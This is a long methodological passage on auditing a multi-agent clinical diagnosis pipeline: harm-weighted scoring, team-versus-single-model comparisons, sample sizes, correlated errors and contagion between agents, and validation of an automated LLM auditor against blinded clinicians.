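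Simple accuracy counts a needless blood test and a missed case of sepsis as one error each. Wu and colleagues instead classified each error by severity. Omitting an action rated 9 or recommending one rated 1 is a severe error. Ratings of 8 and 2 correspond to moderate harm, and 7 and 3 to mild harm. In the 2026 revision of their study, 20 recent models and four commercial clinical tools gave advice with the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing carried the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. These figures describe what could happen if a doctor followed the advice exactly and did nothing else, so they aren't rates of injury to patients.

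The main score in NOHARM combines two measures. Each action has a weight of 1, 8 or 24 for mild, moderate or severe.

recall = weight of appropriate actions recommended ÷ weight of all appropriate actions

precision = weight of appropriate actions recommended ÷ weight of all actions recommended

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose, with invented ratings, that the man with heart failure should receive a diuretic (24), a blood test for strain on the heart (8) and a follow-up appointment (1). The pipeline recommends the blood test and the appointment but omits the diuretic, and it adds an antibiotic that the experts consider moderately harmful (8). It covers two of the three appropriate actions, but its recall is only 9/33 = 27%. Its precision is 9/17 = 53%, and its F1 is 0.36.

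The weights call for some caution, because Wu and colleagues chose 1, 8 and 24 to keep the ranking of models stable, not because anyone had shown that a severe harm is three times as bad as a moderate one. They also counted a harm as severe only if all three doctors rated it so. This prevents one alarmed reviewer from making a harm count as severe, but it also means that an omission only two of the doctors consider severe is counted as moderate. For a hospital, a count of severe errors linked to the numbered hazards is easier to act on than an F1 score, and the auditor should list the cases with split ratings beside that count.

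Whether an omission counts as a failure also depends on what the recommendation was supposed to contain, which the auditor can check against the statement of intended use. Wu and colleagues note that their automated grader was strict and often marked an action as missing when the text only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model may not treat as part of the question. The pneumonia pipeline has to give findings for and against each diagnosis, so leaving out the missed diuretic is a clear failure. Its intended use doesn't include arranging follow-up, so the auditor shouldn't penalise it for leaving that out.

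The harm from omissions can vary sharply by topic, even for one model. *IatroBench* (2026), a preregistered study, scores this harm from 0 to 4 in each scenario. In one scenario from its "harm reduction" group, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five repeats, while four of the other five models averaged 0.2 or less. But in the "golden hour" group, most of GPT-5.2's scores were 0 or 1.

Seven cells for GPT-5.2 in the same results are empty because the model gave no response. Zhu and colleagues similarly left five pathology questions out of their total because one model's content filter blocked them. Excluding such cases is reasonable when comparing designs, but in an emergency department a missing response is also an omission. The auditor should count it as a failure or at least report it separately.

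### Comparing the team with one model

A team of agents costs more to run than a single model and has more points where errors can occur. If a single model performs as well, the hospital has no reason to accept the extra risk. Both must be tested on the same cases, because a difference of a few points could easily come from differences between the patients.

Zhu and colleagues ran this comparison for all six of their systems. They gave four single models 100 multiple-choice questions from each of six collections, for a total of 2,400 single-model cases. Each team then answered the same questions, giving 144 comparisons between a team and its own model working alone. The team scored higher in 57 comparisons, the same in 17 and lower in 70.

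| Questions | Team higher | Equal | Team lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (licensing exam) | 6 | 2 | 16 |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 8 | 3 | 13 |
| MedXpertQA (advanced clinical exams) | 13 | 5 | 6 |
| PathVQA (pathology images) | 4 | 3 | 17 |
| VQA-RAD (radiology images) | 14 | 1 | 9 |
| SLAKE (radiology images) | 12 | 3 | 9 |

The largest gain was 10 points and the largest loss was 14. Teams did relatively well on MedXpertQA, where the single models scored between 17% and 66%, and poorly on the licensing exam, where there was little room for improvement. HealthcareAgent, in which separate agents check a draft answer for ethical problems, emergencies and medical errors, had the worst record. It scored below its own model in 18 of 24 comparisons. Its checks might still prevent harm by producing good warnings, which multiple-choice scores don't measure.

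Many of these differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. On the 100 research-abstract questions, for example, ColaCare scored 69 and GPT-5.2 alone scored 77. Only the questions that one got right and the other got wrong help show whether this gap is real. In an invented split, ColaCare might have corrected 3 of GPT-5.2's errors and introduced 11 new ones. If the team made no real difference, each of those 14 questions would be equally likely to favor either system, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time. An eight-point gap on 100 questions is therefore only suggestive. All six teams scored below GPT-5.2 on these abstracts, but this is weaker evidence than six independent comparisons would be, because a single GPT-5.2 score that was high by chance would make every team look worse.

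A fair test also gives the single model a similar amount of computing. If the pipeline calls a language model 15 times per patient, the single model can answer 15 times and give its most common answer. *MedAgentBoard* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025), an earlier comparison by some of the same researchers, included this method. A single model that reasoned step by step and answered repeatedly got the top score on the licensing exam, 89.9%. Teams helped make data-analysis work more complete. On image questions and predictions from hospital records, specialised conventional models generally did better than teams or single language models. These results suggest a third comparison for the pneumonia pipeline, with an ordinary X-ray classifier in place of the radiology agent.

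NOHARM reports more favorable results for teams. Wu and colleagues had models review their own answers, review another model's answer, or combine several answers into one. Some of these teams beat the best single model, but the gain depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer. Scores averaged 2.6 points higher when models reviewed another model's work than when they reviewed their own.

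The kind of question may partly explain the difference from Zhu and colleagues' results. Most severe errors in NOHARM are omissions from an open-ended plan, and a second reader can add a missing item. A second reader can only keep or change a multiple-choice answer. Wu and colleagues also passed the whole case to every agent. In the pneumonia pipeline, the specialists receive a 150-word summary, and a reviewer cannot restore a fact it never received.

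### Testing stability

A doctor who submits the same patient twice should get the same advice. In PhysicianBench, GPT-5.5 completed 46.3% of tasks on an average run but only 28% on all three runs. If every task had the same 46.3% chance of success, the model would complete about 10% of tasks three times in a row (0.463³). The actual figure is much higher because the model completes some tasks almost every time and others almost never. An auditor should therefore repeat failed cases, as she does in replay, because a fault that appears every time needs a different repair from one that appears in about one run in five, which a single run can miss.

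The auditor next changes the wording or order of a case without changing its medical meaning. For the man with heart failure, the auditor might move the nurse's note to the top of the record, write "water tablets" for "diuretic" or swap the order in which the specialists speak. A clinician should confirm that no change affects the correct answer. For each case in NOHARM, specialists chose ten such variants from 20 written by a language model.

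But some answers would have changed anyway. Cajas Ordóñez, Munnangi and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Catching Agents*, allow for this by submitting the unchanged case twice and subtracting:

effect of the change = share of answers that differ after the change − share that differ on an unchanged repeat

Subtracting the rate at which answers change on unchanged repeats can remove most of an apparent problem. One study added marks such as a watermark or a corner tag to 35 chest X-rays, always outside the relevant anatomy. The model's answer changed in 20% to 34% of cases, depending on the mark, but it also changed in 23% of cases when the original X-rays were submitted twice. Only the watermark's rate was much higher than that, by 11 points, or about four images. In a larger set of 834 X-rays, the rate for every mark was within 3 points of the 17% measured on unchanged repeats.

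The repeats must use the same settings as the main test. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues ran their main tests with the randomness setting at zero but ran the unchanged repeats at a higher one, and they acknowledge that this inflates the amount subtracted. On the one set of images they ran at both settings, the watermark's effect was −3 points at the higher setting and +11 at zero. An auditor should run both the main tests and the repeats at the setting the hospital will use.

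Every model's score in NOHARM also fell when the wording changed, though the clinical tools' scores fell less than those of the general ones. Part of that fall may be due to chance, because Wu and colleagues plot the worst score among a growing number of variants. The worst of ten scores tends to be lower than the worst of two even when wording has no effect.

A pipeline that diagnoses everyone with pneumonia would pass all these tests, so the auditor also needs pairs of cases in which changing a relevant fact should change the advice. If she deletes the missed diuretic and the heart failure from the record and the recommendation stays the same, the pipeline probably wasn't using them.

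### Results for different groups of patients

Suppose 75 of the 500 invented test cases from earlier were patients with heart failure. The pipeline could have reached its overall accuracy of 84% (420 cases) while being right for only 45 of those 75 patients (60%), compared with 375 of the other 425 (88%).

With only 75 patients, the 95% confidence interval around that 60% runs from about 49% to 71%. To narrow it to 5 points either side, the auditor would need about 370 patients with heart failure, so she has to choose the important groups before collecting cases. For this pipeline, they might include people over 80, people who needed an interpreter and patients too ill to stand for their X-ray, whose images are often poorer. She should check severe errors as well as accuracy in each group, because two groups can have the same accuracy even when the errors in one are more severe.

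Published breakdowns of results can rest on very few tasks. PhysicianBench gives results for eight groups of specialties, and GPT-5.5 ranged from 29.2% in kidney and urological medicine to almost 60% in hormone disorders. In cardiology, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 38.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 27.8%. These percentages imply that cardiology had just six tasks, each run three times, so the two models succeeded in 7 and 5 out of 18 runs. A breakdown by specialty also doesn't show whether a system works equally well for women and men, or for patients whose notes are short.

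### How many cases are enough

Severe errors should be rare, and a test can easily contain none. That doesn't mean the true rate is zero. If the pipeline makes a severe error in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

With no severe errors in 300 cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on the severe error rate is 3/300, or about 1%. In a hypothetical hospital that sees 10,000 such patients a year, a rate of 1% would mean 100 severe errors. The auditor needs about 3,000 cases without a severe error to lower the bound to 0.1%. One severe error in *n* cases raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6% for 300 cases.

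A test of exactly that size is hard to pass, even for a good pipeline. If the pipeline's true error rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only about a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cases without an error. The auditor can plan a larger test that allows a few errors, but she has to fix the number of cases and the number of allowed errors beforehand. If she keeps adding cases until the bound looks acceptable, the calculation is no longer valid.

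The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, and near-duplicates aren't. If the pipeline handles the man with heart failure correctly, it will probably handle 20 rewordings of him correctly too. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect:

effective number of cases = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of versions of each case and *ρ* measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. NOHARM's 1,100 items are 100 cases in 11 versions each, and Wu and colleagues report a *ρ* between 0.5 and 0.85. By this formula, the 1,100 items are equivalent to about 116 to 183 independent ones. If a pipeline made no severe errors on any of them, the bound would be roughly 1.6% to 2.6%, compared with 0.3% for 1,100 separate patients. These figures are only a guide, because *ρ* for severe errors alone may differ. Wu and colleagues account for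 the similarity between versions in their own confidence intervals by treating each original case and all its versions as one unit.

Duplicates can also enter a test without anyone rewording a case. The 35 chest X-rays in *Agents Catching Agents* came from only ten patients, one of whom contributed 12, and Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues adjusted the confidence interval for their experiment on those images to account for this. Hospital archives can contain similar duplicates, since a man with heart failure may come in breathless four times in one winter. The auditor should count him once, or at least group his visits in the analysis.

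## Measuring whether agents spread one another's errors

To judge whether a doctor should trust a recommendation more when the screen shows "3 of 3", the auditor needs to know how often the specialist agents make the same mistake on the same patient, and why. The pipeline's overall score doesn't show this.

### How often a unanimous team is wrong

Suppose, for illustration, that each of three agents is wrong in 20% of cases and that there are only two possible answers, pneumonia or no pneumonia. Agents that are all wrong must then agree with one another. If their errors are independent:

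all three wrong = 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

all three right = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

share of unanimous answers that are wrong = 0.008 ÷ (0.008 + 0.512) = 1.5%

Now suppose that in half of all cases the three agents share a single answer, which is wrong 20% of the time. In the other half, they answer independently, as before.

all three wrong = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.008 = 0.104

all three right = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.512 = 0.656

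share of unanimous answers that are wrong = 0.104 ÷ (0.104 + 0.656) = 13.7%

Each agent is as accurate as before, but a unanimous answer is now about nine times as likely to be wrong. In 500 cases, the independent agents would all agree in 260 and be wrong in 4 of those, while the agents with shared draws would all agree in 380 and be wrong in 52. The majority answer is also right less often with shared draws (84.8% of cases against 89.6%), so a high rate of agreement is not by itself a sign of quality.

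The gap between independent and shared draws grows when there are more than two possible answers. If there are four diagnoses and the three wrong ones are equally likely, independent agents that are all wrong will pick the same wrong diagnosis one time in nine. Then 0.17% of their unanimous answers are wrong, while the figure for shared draws is still 13.3%.

An auditor with a reference standard can directly measure whether agents spread one another's errors. She takes the cases in which all three specialist agents agreed, calculates the share that were wrong, and compares it with the share expected from the agents' individual error rates if their errors were independent.

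She can also express the overlap as a number of votes, by applying the design effect to agents instead of repeated versions of one patient:

effective number of votes = *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *N* is the number of agents and *ρ* is the correlation between two agents' errors. In the example with shared draws, *ρ* is 0.5, so three votes count as 1.5 independent votes. More agents would add little, because the result cannot exceed 1/*ρ*, which is 2. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same limit for majority voting.

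Measured correlations can be high. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language models that graded text, which made them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all fail on fewer than one. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors. Neither panel diagnosed patients, so an auditor can use the formula but has to measure *ρ* on her own cases.

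### Three causes of a shared error

All three specialists could misdiagnose the man with heart failure for any of three reasons. They may run on the same language model, or on models trained on similar text, and so make the same mistakes. They may all have received the summary that left out his diuretic, or one may have influenced the others through its messages. The screen would show "3 of 3" in each case, but each cause needs a different fix. The auditor can tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time.

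| Cause | What stays the same | What the auditor changes | Evidence for this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common model or training | Complete, checked record; no messages | The language model behind one agent | Agents working alone give the same wrong answer, and do so less often after the change |
| Common faulty input | Models; no messages | The error in the summary, which she corrects | Several agents' wrong answers disappear together |
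| Influence through messages | Models and patient data | Whether the agent sees its peers' answers | The agent moves to its peers' wrong answer |

The causes can also combine. An agent will probably accept a peer's diagnosis of pneumonia more readily when the summary doesn't mention the diuretic. An auditor with enough budget can run all eight combinations of same or mixed models, faulty or corrected summary, and hidden or visible messages.

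### Errors that come with the model

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, isolated the effect of sharing a model by asking Qwen3-8B, a small open model, each medical exam question eight times. In the first round, no run had access to another's answer. All eight answers matched on 59% of the licensing-exam questions, and 100 of those 746 unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. The similarity to the invented 13.7% is a coincidence. On a much harder set of questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. For a medical reasoning model of similar size, the error rate among unanimous answers on the licensing exam was lower, at 6.2%. Some of these errors may come from flaws in the questions or answer keys, which were also the same for all eight runs.

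When the eight answers differed, the system retrieved documents, showed the model its earlier answers and asked again, for up to eight rounds. Its prompt told the model to answer "towards lower entropy", in effect telling it to converge. By the fourth round, 58.2% of the answers the runs settled on were wrong. Harder questions take longer to settle, so this doesn't prove that the discussion caused the errors. But instant and late agreement would look the same on a screen that reports only the final vote, so the auditor should break down error rates by the round in which the agents agreed.

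Wang and colleagues also challenged the immediate unanimous answers with documents that argued against them. Across three sets of questions, the majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases where it had been wrong and 3.3% to 5.5% of cases where it had been right. On the licensing exam, telling the model to play devil's advocate without documents changed none of the 746 answers. Contrary evidence therefore helps expose a shared misconception, although most of the wrong answers did not change. The tests used only small models and multiple-choice questions.

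Different models also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to general exam questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. In a second collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so a hospital that buys the three best models may not get independent opinions.

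Random choice is a generous baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two doctors who have never met might both mistake fluid at the base of a lung for pneumonia. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter comparison. Its measure is:

shared wrong answers = pairs of answers that are wrong and identical ÷ pairs in which at least one answer is wrong

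In the hypothetical team with shared draws, two agents would give the same wrong answer in 60 of 500 cases and at least one would be wrong in 140, an overlap of 43%. For independent agents, the overlap would be 20 out of 180, or 11%. The study then uses the other models in the test to estimate how likely models are to choose each wrong answer, and counts only the overlap beyond that as specific to the pair. This adjustment helps find the cause of an overlap, but it shouldn't reassure the doctor, because a unanimous mistake on a hard case harms the patient just as much.

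Some evidence from medicine suggests that mixing models brings little gain. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a majority vote of twelve models scored 88.0% on medical exam questions, and the best single model scored 88.3%. Even the best committee picked with hindsight, a group of four, reached only 89.4%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) suggests that shared errors are the reason. At least one of its 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, because models that failed usually chose the same wrong option. These results come from votes on exam questions, and a team that writes open-ended treatment plans could behave differently.

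### Errors that come with the input

To test for a faulty input, the auditor corrects the summary and asks each specialist agent again separately. If all three change their answer from pneumonia to heart failure after the diuretic is restored, the faulty summary caused their agreement. The auditor can also remove a fact from a correct summary and count how many agents change their answers.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, planted factual errors in six arrangements of agents that answered general-knowledge questions. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the error was in the input that all the agents shared. It fell by about 2 to 4 points when the error was in one agent's input, probably because the other agents still had a correct version of the facts.

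The agents' arrangement also mattered. With one model, a densely connected network of agents fell from 38% to 8% when they all received the error, while a design with rounds of feedback fell only from 34% to 28%. All the models were from the Qwen family, and the questions required combining facts from Wikipedia articles. The results don't show how many points a clinical pipeline would lose, but they are a good reason to test the intake agent's summary before the specialists' conversation.

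### Testing for influence through messages

The test for influence compares an agent with itself. For the internal-medicine agent, the auditor would proceed as follows:

1. Choose cases with a settled right answer, and write down one plausible wrong answer for each.
2. Give the agent the patient's data, without any peer's opinion, and save its answer.
3. Start a new session with the same model version, settings and data, add messages in which peers give the wrong answer, and save the agent's new answer.
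4. Repeat both conditions, to see how much the answers vary by chance.
5. Subtract.

contagion = share giving the peers' wrong answer after seeing it − share giving that same answer alone

Suppose the test includes 100 invented patients who have heart failure and no pneumonia. The agent diagnoses pneumonia in 20 of them when it works alone and in 50 after it sees two peers diagnose pneumonia, so contagion is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30. This is a net figure, and the agent may have switched to pneumonia in 34 cases and away from it in 4. The auditor should report both numbers, along with how many of the 34 patients the agent had diagnosed correctly before it saw its peers' answers.

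The patient's data must be the same in both conditions. In the pneumonia pipeline, the internal-medicine agent never receives the X-ray, so it has good reason to rely on the radiology report, and withholding the report would also remove evidence. Instead, the auditor can give the agent a description of the X-ray in both conditions ("hazy area at the base of the right lung") and add the words "consistent with pneumonia" only in the condition with peers, so that any difference comes from the added opinion.

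The auditor also has to choose which wrong answer to use before seeing what the agent says alone. If the auditor waits and then picks an answer the agent didn't give, the measured rate of that answer when the agent works alone is zero by design. Any later switch to it will count as contagion, even if the agent would sometimes have given that answer on a second attempt alone.

Peers can also correct an agent's errors, so the auditor should run another set of tests in which the peers are right. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that peers who agreed on a wrong answer misled initially correct models more effectively than peers who agreed on the right answer corrected initially wrong ones. Labeling a source as authoritative made models more likely to choose its answer, whether or not it was correct. This research was not specific to medicine, and the balance could differ for medical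 questions. If the same asymmetry holds, exchanging opinions helps only when the agents' first answers are right often enough to outweigh it.

### What scripted peers did to medical agents

Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues ran the paired test on medical material. Every agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash or the cheaper Flash-Lite, and the peers' statements were scripted. In the main test on exam questions, the peers gave an answer without reasons. On chest X-rays from three public collections (NIH ChestX-ray14, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert), they gave a wrong yes-or-no reading. In some tests, an incorrect flag from an automated "pre-screen" system replaced the peers' statements.

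| Test | Gave the wrong answer after exposure | Gave it alone | Contagion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, one peer | 0 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Exam questions, two peers | 15 of 40 | 0, by design | 0.375 |
| NIH films (35), two peers | 97–100% | 40–46% | 0.54–0.57 |
| MIMIC-CXR films (91), two peers | 90% | 43% | 0.47 |
| MIMIC-CXR films (183), false system flag | 70% | 40% | 0.30 |
| CheXpert films (150), two peers | 92 of 150 | no valid comparison | – |
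| CheXpert films (150), false system flag | 1 of 150 | no valid comparison | – |

On the exam questions, one bare wrong answer had no effect, but two had a large effect. In 12 of the 15 cases in which the agent adopted the wrong answer, it had answered correctly on its own. The samples are small, so 0 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 14%, and 15 out of 40 with a rate anywhere from roughly 24% to 53%.

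A single peer can also mislead an agent. When peers supported the wrong answer with reasons drawn from the patient's case, the agent adopted it on 73% of hard exam questions with one peer and 85% with two. One peer with specific reasons had about the same effect as two with generic ones. The radiology agent in the pneumonia pipeline is this kind of peer, because its report describes the patient's own film.

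The agent was also more likely to adopt a wrong answer when the answer was worded confidently. In 100 cases, it adopted the confident version 42 times and a hedged version of the same answer 14 times. It followed only the confident version in 29 cases and only the hedged version in one, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Both versions rested on the same findings, which suggests that an agent whose prompt makes it sound confident could sway the others for no medical reason.

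Discussion may also raise confidence without adding evidence. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example in which agents debated a claim about spider behaviour. One agent began with 0.63 confidence in the right answer. Three rounds later, after repeated exposure to a weak but plausible explanation, it had 0.80 confidence in the wrong one. This single example doesn't show how often such shifts happen in medicine, but one could decide a diagnosis if the pipeline weights votes by stated confidence, as ReConcile does.

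The chest X-rays produced larger effects than any other images or text. The agent alone misread 40% to 46% of the NIH films, so contagion could not have exceeded about 0.60, and two peers raised it almost to that limit. Some of the films again carried added marks, but making the watermark three times as visible on the MIMIC-CXR films did not increase contagion. The peers' opinion seems to have mattered much more than the mark. It is less clear that images make agents more suggestible than text does, because the exam questions had several options and the X-rays only two.

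The false system flag raised the rate of wrong answers by 0.22 to 0.53 on three sets of text questions, depending on the model and the set, and by 0.30 on MIMIC-CXR films. It changed almost nothing on CheXpert films, even though two peers presented as senior radiologists led the agent to the wrong reading in 61% of cases. Nobody has explained the difference. For the pneumonia pipeline, the practical response is to test the agents with a false version of any automated alert they receive.

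### How much weight these results can bear

The study covers one family of models, so it can't show whether agents from different companies would influence one another as much. Its samples are also small. After allowing for repeated films of the same patients, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues estimate the contagion on the NIH films at between 0.36 and 0.68, and even the lower figure is large.

Scripted peers are always wrong and always agree, which is rarely true of real colleagues, so the test measures how an agent responds to that situation but not how often it arises. The auditor needs both figures. If two specialists give the same wrong answer in 8% of cases (an invented figure), and the third then abandons a right answer in 37.5% of those, contagion would add a wrong vote in 0.08 × 0.375 = 3% of all cases. She can estimate how often two specialists share a wrong answer from the first answers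 in the pipeline's traces.

Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues withdrew five parts of their experiment after finding that their definition of the outcome made failure impossible. They relabelled four more parts as raw rates and warn that they may have missed others. The CheXpert figures are among the raw rates because the films the agent read "alone" did not provide an independent comparison.

The images also had a technical fault. The software drew some of the marks in a default font whose letters change slightly between versions of the imaging library. A new version produced slightly different images, and the system queried the model again instead of reporting a mismatch with its stored answers. In an independent repeat of one MIMIC-CXR test, about half of the 417 individual results differed from the originals, although the new run gave the same results when repeated. The CheXpert films carried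 no added marks, so this fault shouldn't affect them. However, the CheXpert test lacks the proper comparison that the font-dependent tests have, so none of the strongest X-ray evidence is free of both problems.

An auditor can still adopt the design, which is better established than any of the numbers. The same study also varied the agents' instructions and compared ways of detecting contagion, including private re-querying, which means asking an agent the question again without its peers' messages.

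### Misleading hints from people

Wrong opinions can also enter from outside the team. A triage nurse might write "?pneumonia" in the notes, or a doctor might type a suggestion while the agents are working. In *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*, Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026) simulated this with a team in which a doctor agent questioned a patient agent, ordered tests and could consult a specialist agent. Another agent, which knew the correct diagnosis, wrote the "human" hints. A typical hint suggested considering infectious diseases, particularly viral encephalitis. Liu and colleagues inserted each hint at a turn where the doctor agent's leading diagnosis had shifted sharply.

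Across 50 cases, wrong hints lowered accuracy from 50% to 48%, a difference of one case. Correct hints raised it to 56%, or to 60% when they came with reasons. In a subset of 25 cases in which the diagnosis had shifted sharply during both the patient interview and the specialist consultation, wrong hints lowered accuracy more, from 60% to between 32% and 48%. This is a difference of only three to seven cases, though it makes sense that an agent is easier to mislead when its diagnosis is already unstable.

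The baselines in the study are also hard to reconcile. For another group of 25 cases, Liu and colleagues report 19% accuracy without hints, which a single run of 25 cases can't produce (4 correct would be 16%, and 5 would be 20%). Accuracy was higher than that baseline with every kind of wrong hint. The study tested only GPT-4.1 and involved no people, so it is weak evidence of the effect a real doctor's suggestion would have.

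In one of its transcripts, after the hint about encephalitis, the doctor agent called it an important consideration but still thought a dangerous reaction to haloperidol, an antipsychotic drug, was a strong possibility, citing the patient's rigidity, sweating and long-term use of the drug. The hint was tentative and the agent could see the contrary evidence, whereas the specialists in the pneumonia pipeline would have had no note about the diuretic to help them resist a wrong suggestion. The auditor can also use the paired test to check whether such a suggestion sways them, by adding "?pneumonia" to the triage note in one condition and leaving it out in the other.

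### Errors along a chain

In a sequence of agents, a later agent may repeat an early error, make it worse or correct it. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) tracked individual factual claims through 500 chains of two or three agents that wrote about ten general topics, from DNA to the Roman Empire. They gave each text a hallucination score from 0 to 1 for unsupported content. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. Between one agent and the next, 54.6% of the tracked claims were corrected or weakened, and 7.3% got worse.

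Some of the chains' improvement came from saying less, because the agents removed or wrongly "corrected" 15.2% of the claims. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. In a clinical summary, the lost detail could be the missed diuretic.

The models also seem to have always worked in the same order, because GPT-5.3's overall score matches the average for first agents and LLaMA-3-70B's matches the average for the last agents in three-agent chains. If so, the improvement could be partly due to the change of model and not to reviewing earlier work. To separate these effects, an auditor should rotate the models through the positions. The auditor should also repeat the exercise on patient records, because general topics don't show how a chain treats a clinical detail that appears only once.

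Yu and colleagues offer a way to predict how far an error will travel. They plant an error, compare each agent's input and output with those from a clean run, and estimate how much of a change the agent passes on. They then combine these estimates along the routes that messages take. In a simplified form:

change in an agent's output = sum of (weight × change) over everything the agent received

Suppose, with invented weights, that the radiology agent passes on 0.3 of an error in the summary, and the internal-medicine agent passes on 0.6 of an error in the summary and 0.5 of an error in the radiology report. An error in the shared summary reaches the internal-medicine agent's answer both directly and through the radiology report, so the total passed on is 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.75. If the error is only in the radiology agent's copy of the summary, the total is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

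Yu and colleagues predicted how far errors would spread under different conditions, and their ranking of the conditions had a correlation of about 0.84 with the measured ranking. A simpler model that ignored the intermediate steps had a correlation of 0.47. The predictions were less accurate about the size of the effect, and on questions from ten fields the rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. A language model scored the changes, which adds uncertainty, and none of the tests used patient cases.

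Adding up weights may also misrepresent how agents respond to a group. In the exam-question tests by Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, one bare wrong answer from a peer had no measured effect, while two had a large one. Agreement may have to reach a threshold before an agent adopts its peers' answer, but the single-peer test had only 20 cases, too few to be sure. An auditor could use the predicted ranking to choose which hand-offs to test first, then run the paired test on those with one wrong peer and with two.

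## Checking the automated auditor

An automated auditor is a language model that reads traces and labels failure modes, the defined ways in which a step of the pipeline can go wrong. Human auditors use one because the traces are too long for them to read in full. Zhu and colleagues checked their teams of agents for ten kinds of failure. Checking for just one kind, in which an agent misstates a fact of the case or describes something that isn't in the image, took 38,160 judgements. At two minutes each, these would have taken a clinician about 1,270 hours.

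An automated auditor also makes mistakes. If it reports that the synthesiser overrode a correct minority view in 4% of the pneumonia pipeline's runs, some of those labels will be wrong, and it will have missed other runs where this happened. Clinicians therefore need to label a sample of the same steps without seeing the auditor's labels. The auditor writes a fluent reason for each label, and a clinician who reads that reason first may accept the label with too little checking, a tendency researchers call automation bias.

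### What blinded clinicians found

Zhu and colleagues used Google's Gemini-3-Flash as their auditor. For each of the ten failure modes, they randomly selected 20 steps that the auditor had flagged and 20 that it hadn't, for a total of 400. Three clinical experts from a panel of six judged each step without seeing the auditor's label, and their majority answer became the reference standard.

The experts often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, averaged 0.631 across the ten modes, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement. Compared with the experts' majority answers, the auditor had an average sensitivity of 0.965 (the share of failures it flagged) and an average specificity of 0.808 (the share of failure-free steps it left unflagged). It missed 6 failures and raised 48 false alarms.

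The experts agreed least on three failures closely related to false consensus. Kappa was 0.498 for overriding a correct minority, 0.484 for trusting an agent's role instead of checking the evidence, and 0.414 for ignoring contradictions between the agents' reasons. A different panel might well have labelled some of those steps differently.

Zhu and colleagues' figures don't really support their suggestion that the auditor did worse on the failures that the experts also found hard to judge. The auditor's two lowest scores were for misstated facts and for specialist agents that gave only generic reasoning. The experts' agreement on both was above average, with kappas of 0.720 and 0.707. The auditor had its third-best score on contradictions, where the experts agreed least.

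The experts also saw only the parts of each trace that the researchers thought necessary for each label. This saved time, but the experts could not notice failures visible only in the rest of the trace. For the pneumonia pipeline, the clinicians should be able to open the whole record, including the nurse's note about the diuretic.

### From flags to a failure rate

The auditor missed few failures in the sample (sensitivity 0.965), but the reported sensitivity and specificity can't apply to the full set of traces. The sample was chosen so that the auditor had flagged half of it, while in the full audit it flagged some failures very rarely. For example, it reported an overridden minority in only 3.75% of first synthesis steps, in which the synthesiser combines the agents' opinions for the first time. With the reported specificity of 0.808, it would have flagged about 19% of those steps even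 if none contained a failure.

The sample does give direct estimates of the predictive values, which are the shares of the auditor's positive and negative labels that are correct. Of the 200 positive labels, 152 were right (76%), and of the 200 negative labels, 194 were right (97%). To estimate how often failures really occur, the human auditor adds the correct flags to the failures among the unflagged steps:

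true rate = flagged rate × 0.76 + unflagged rate × 0.03

For a flagged rate of 3.75%, this gives 0.0375 × 0.76 + 0.9625 × 0.03 = 5.7%. Correct flags account for 2.85 of the 5.7 percentage points, so the automated auditor would have found about half of the true failures. The 3% error rate among negative labels accounts for the other half because nearly all the labels are negative.

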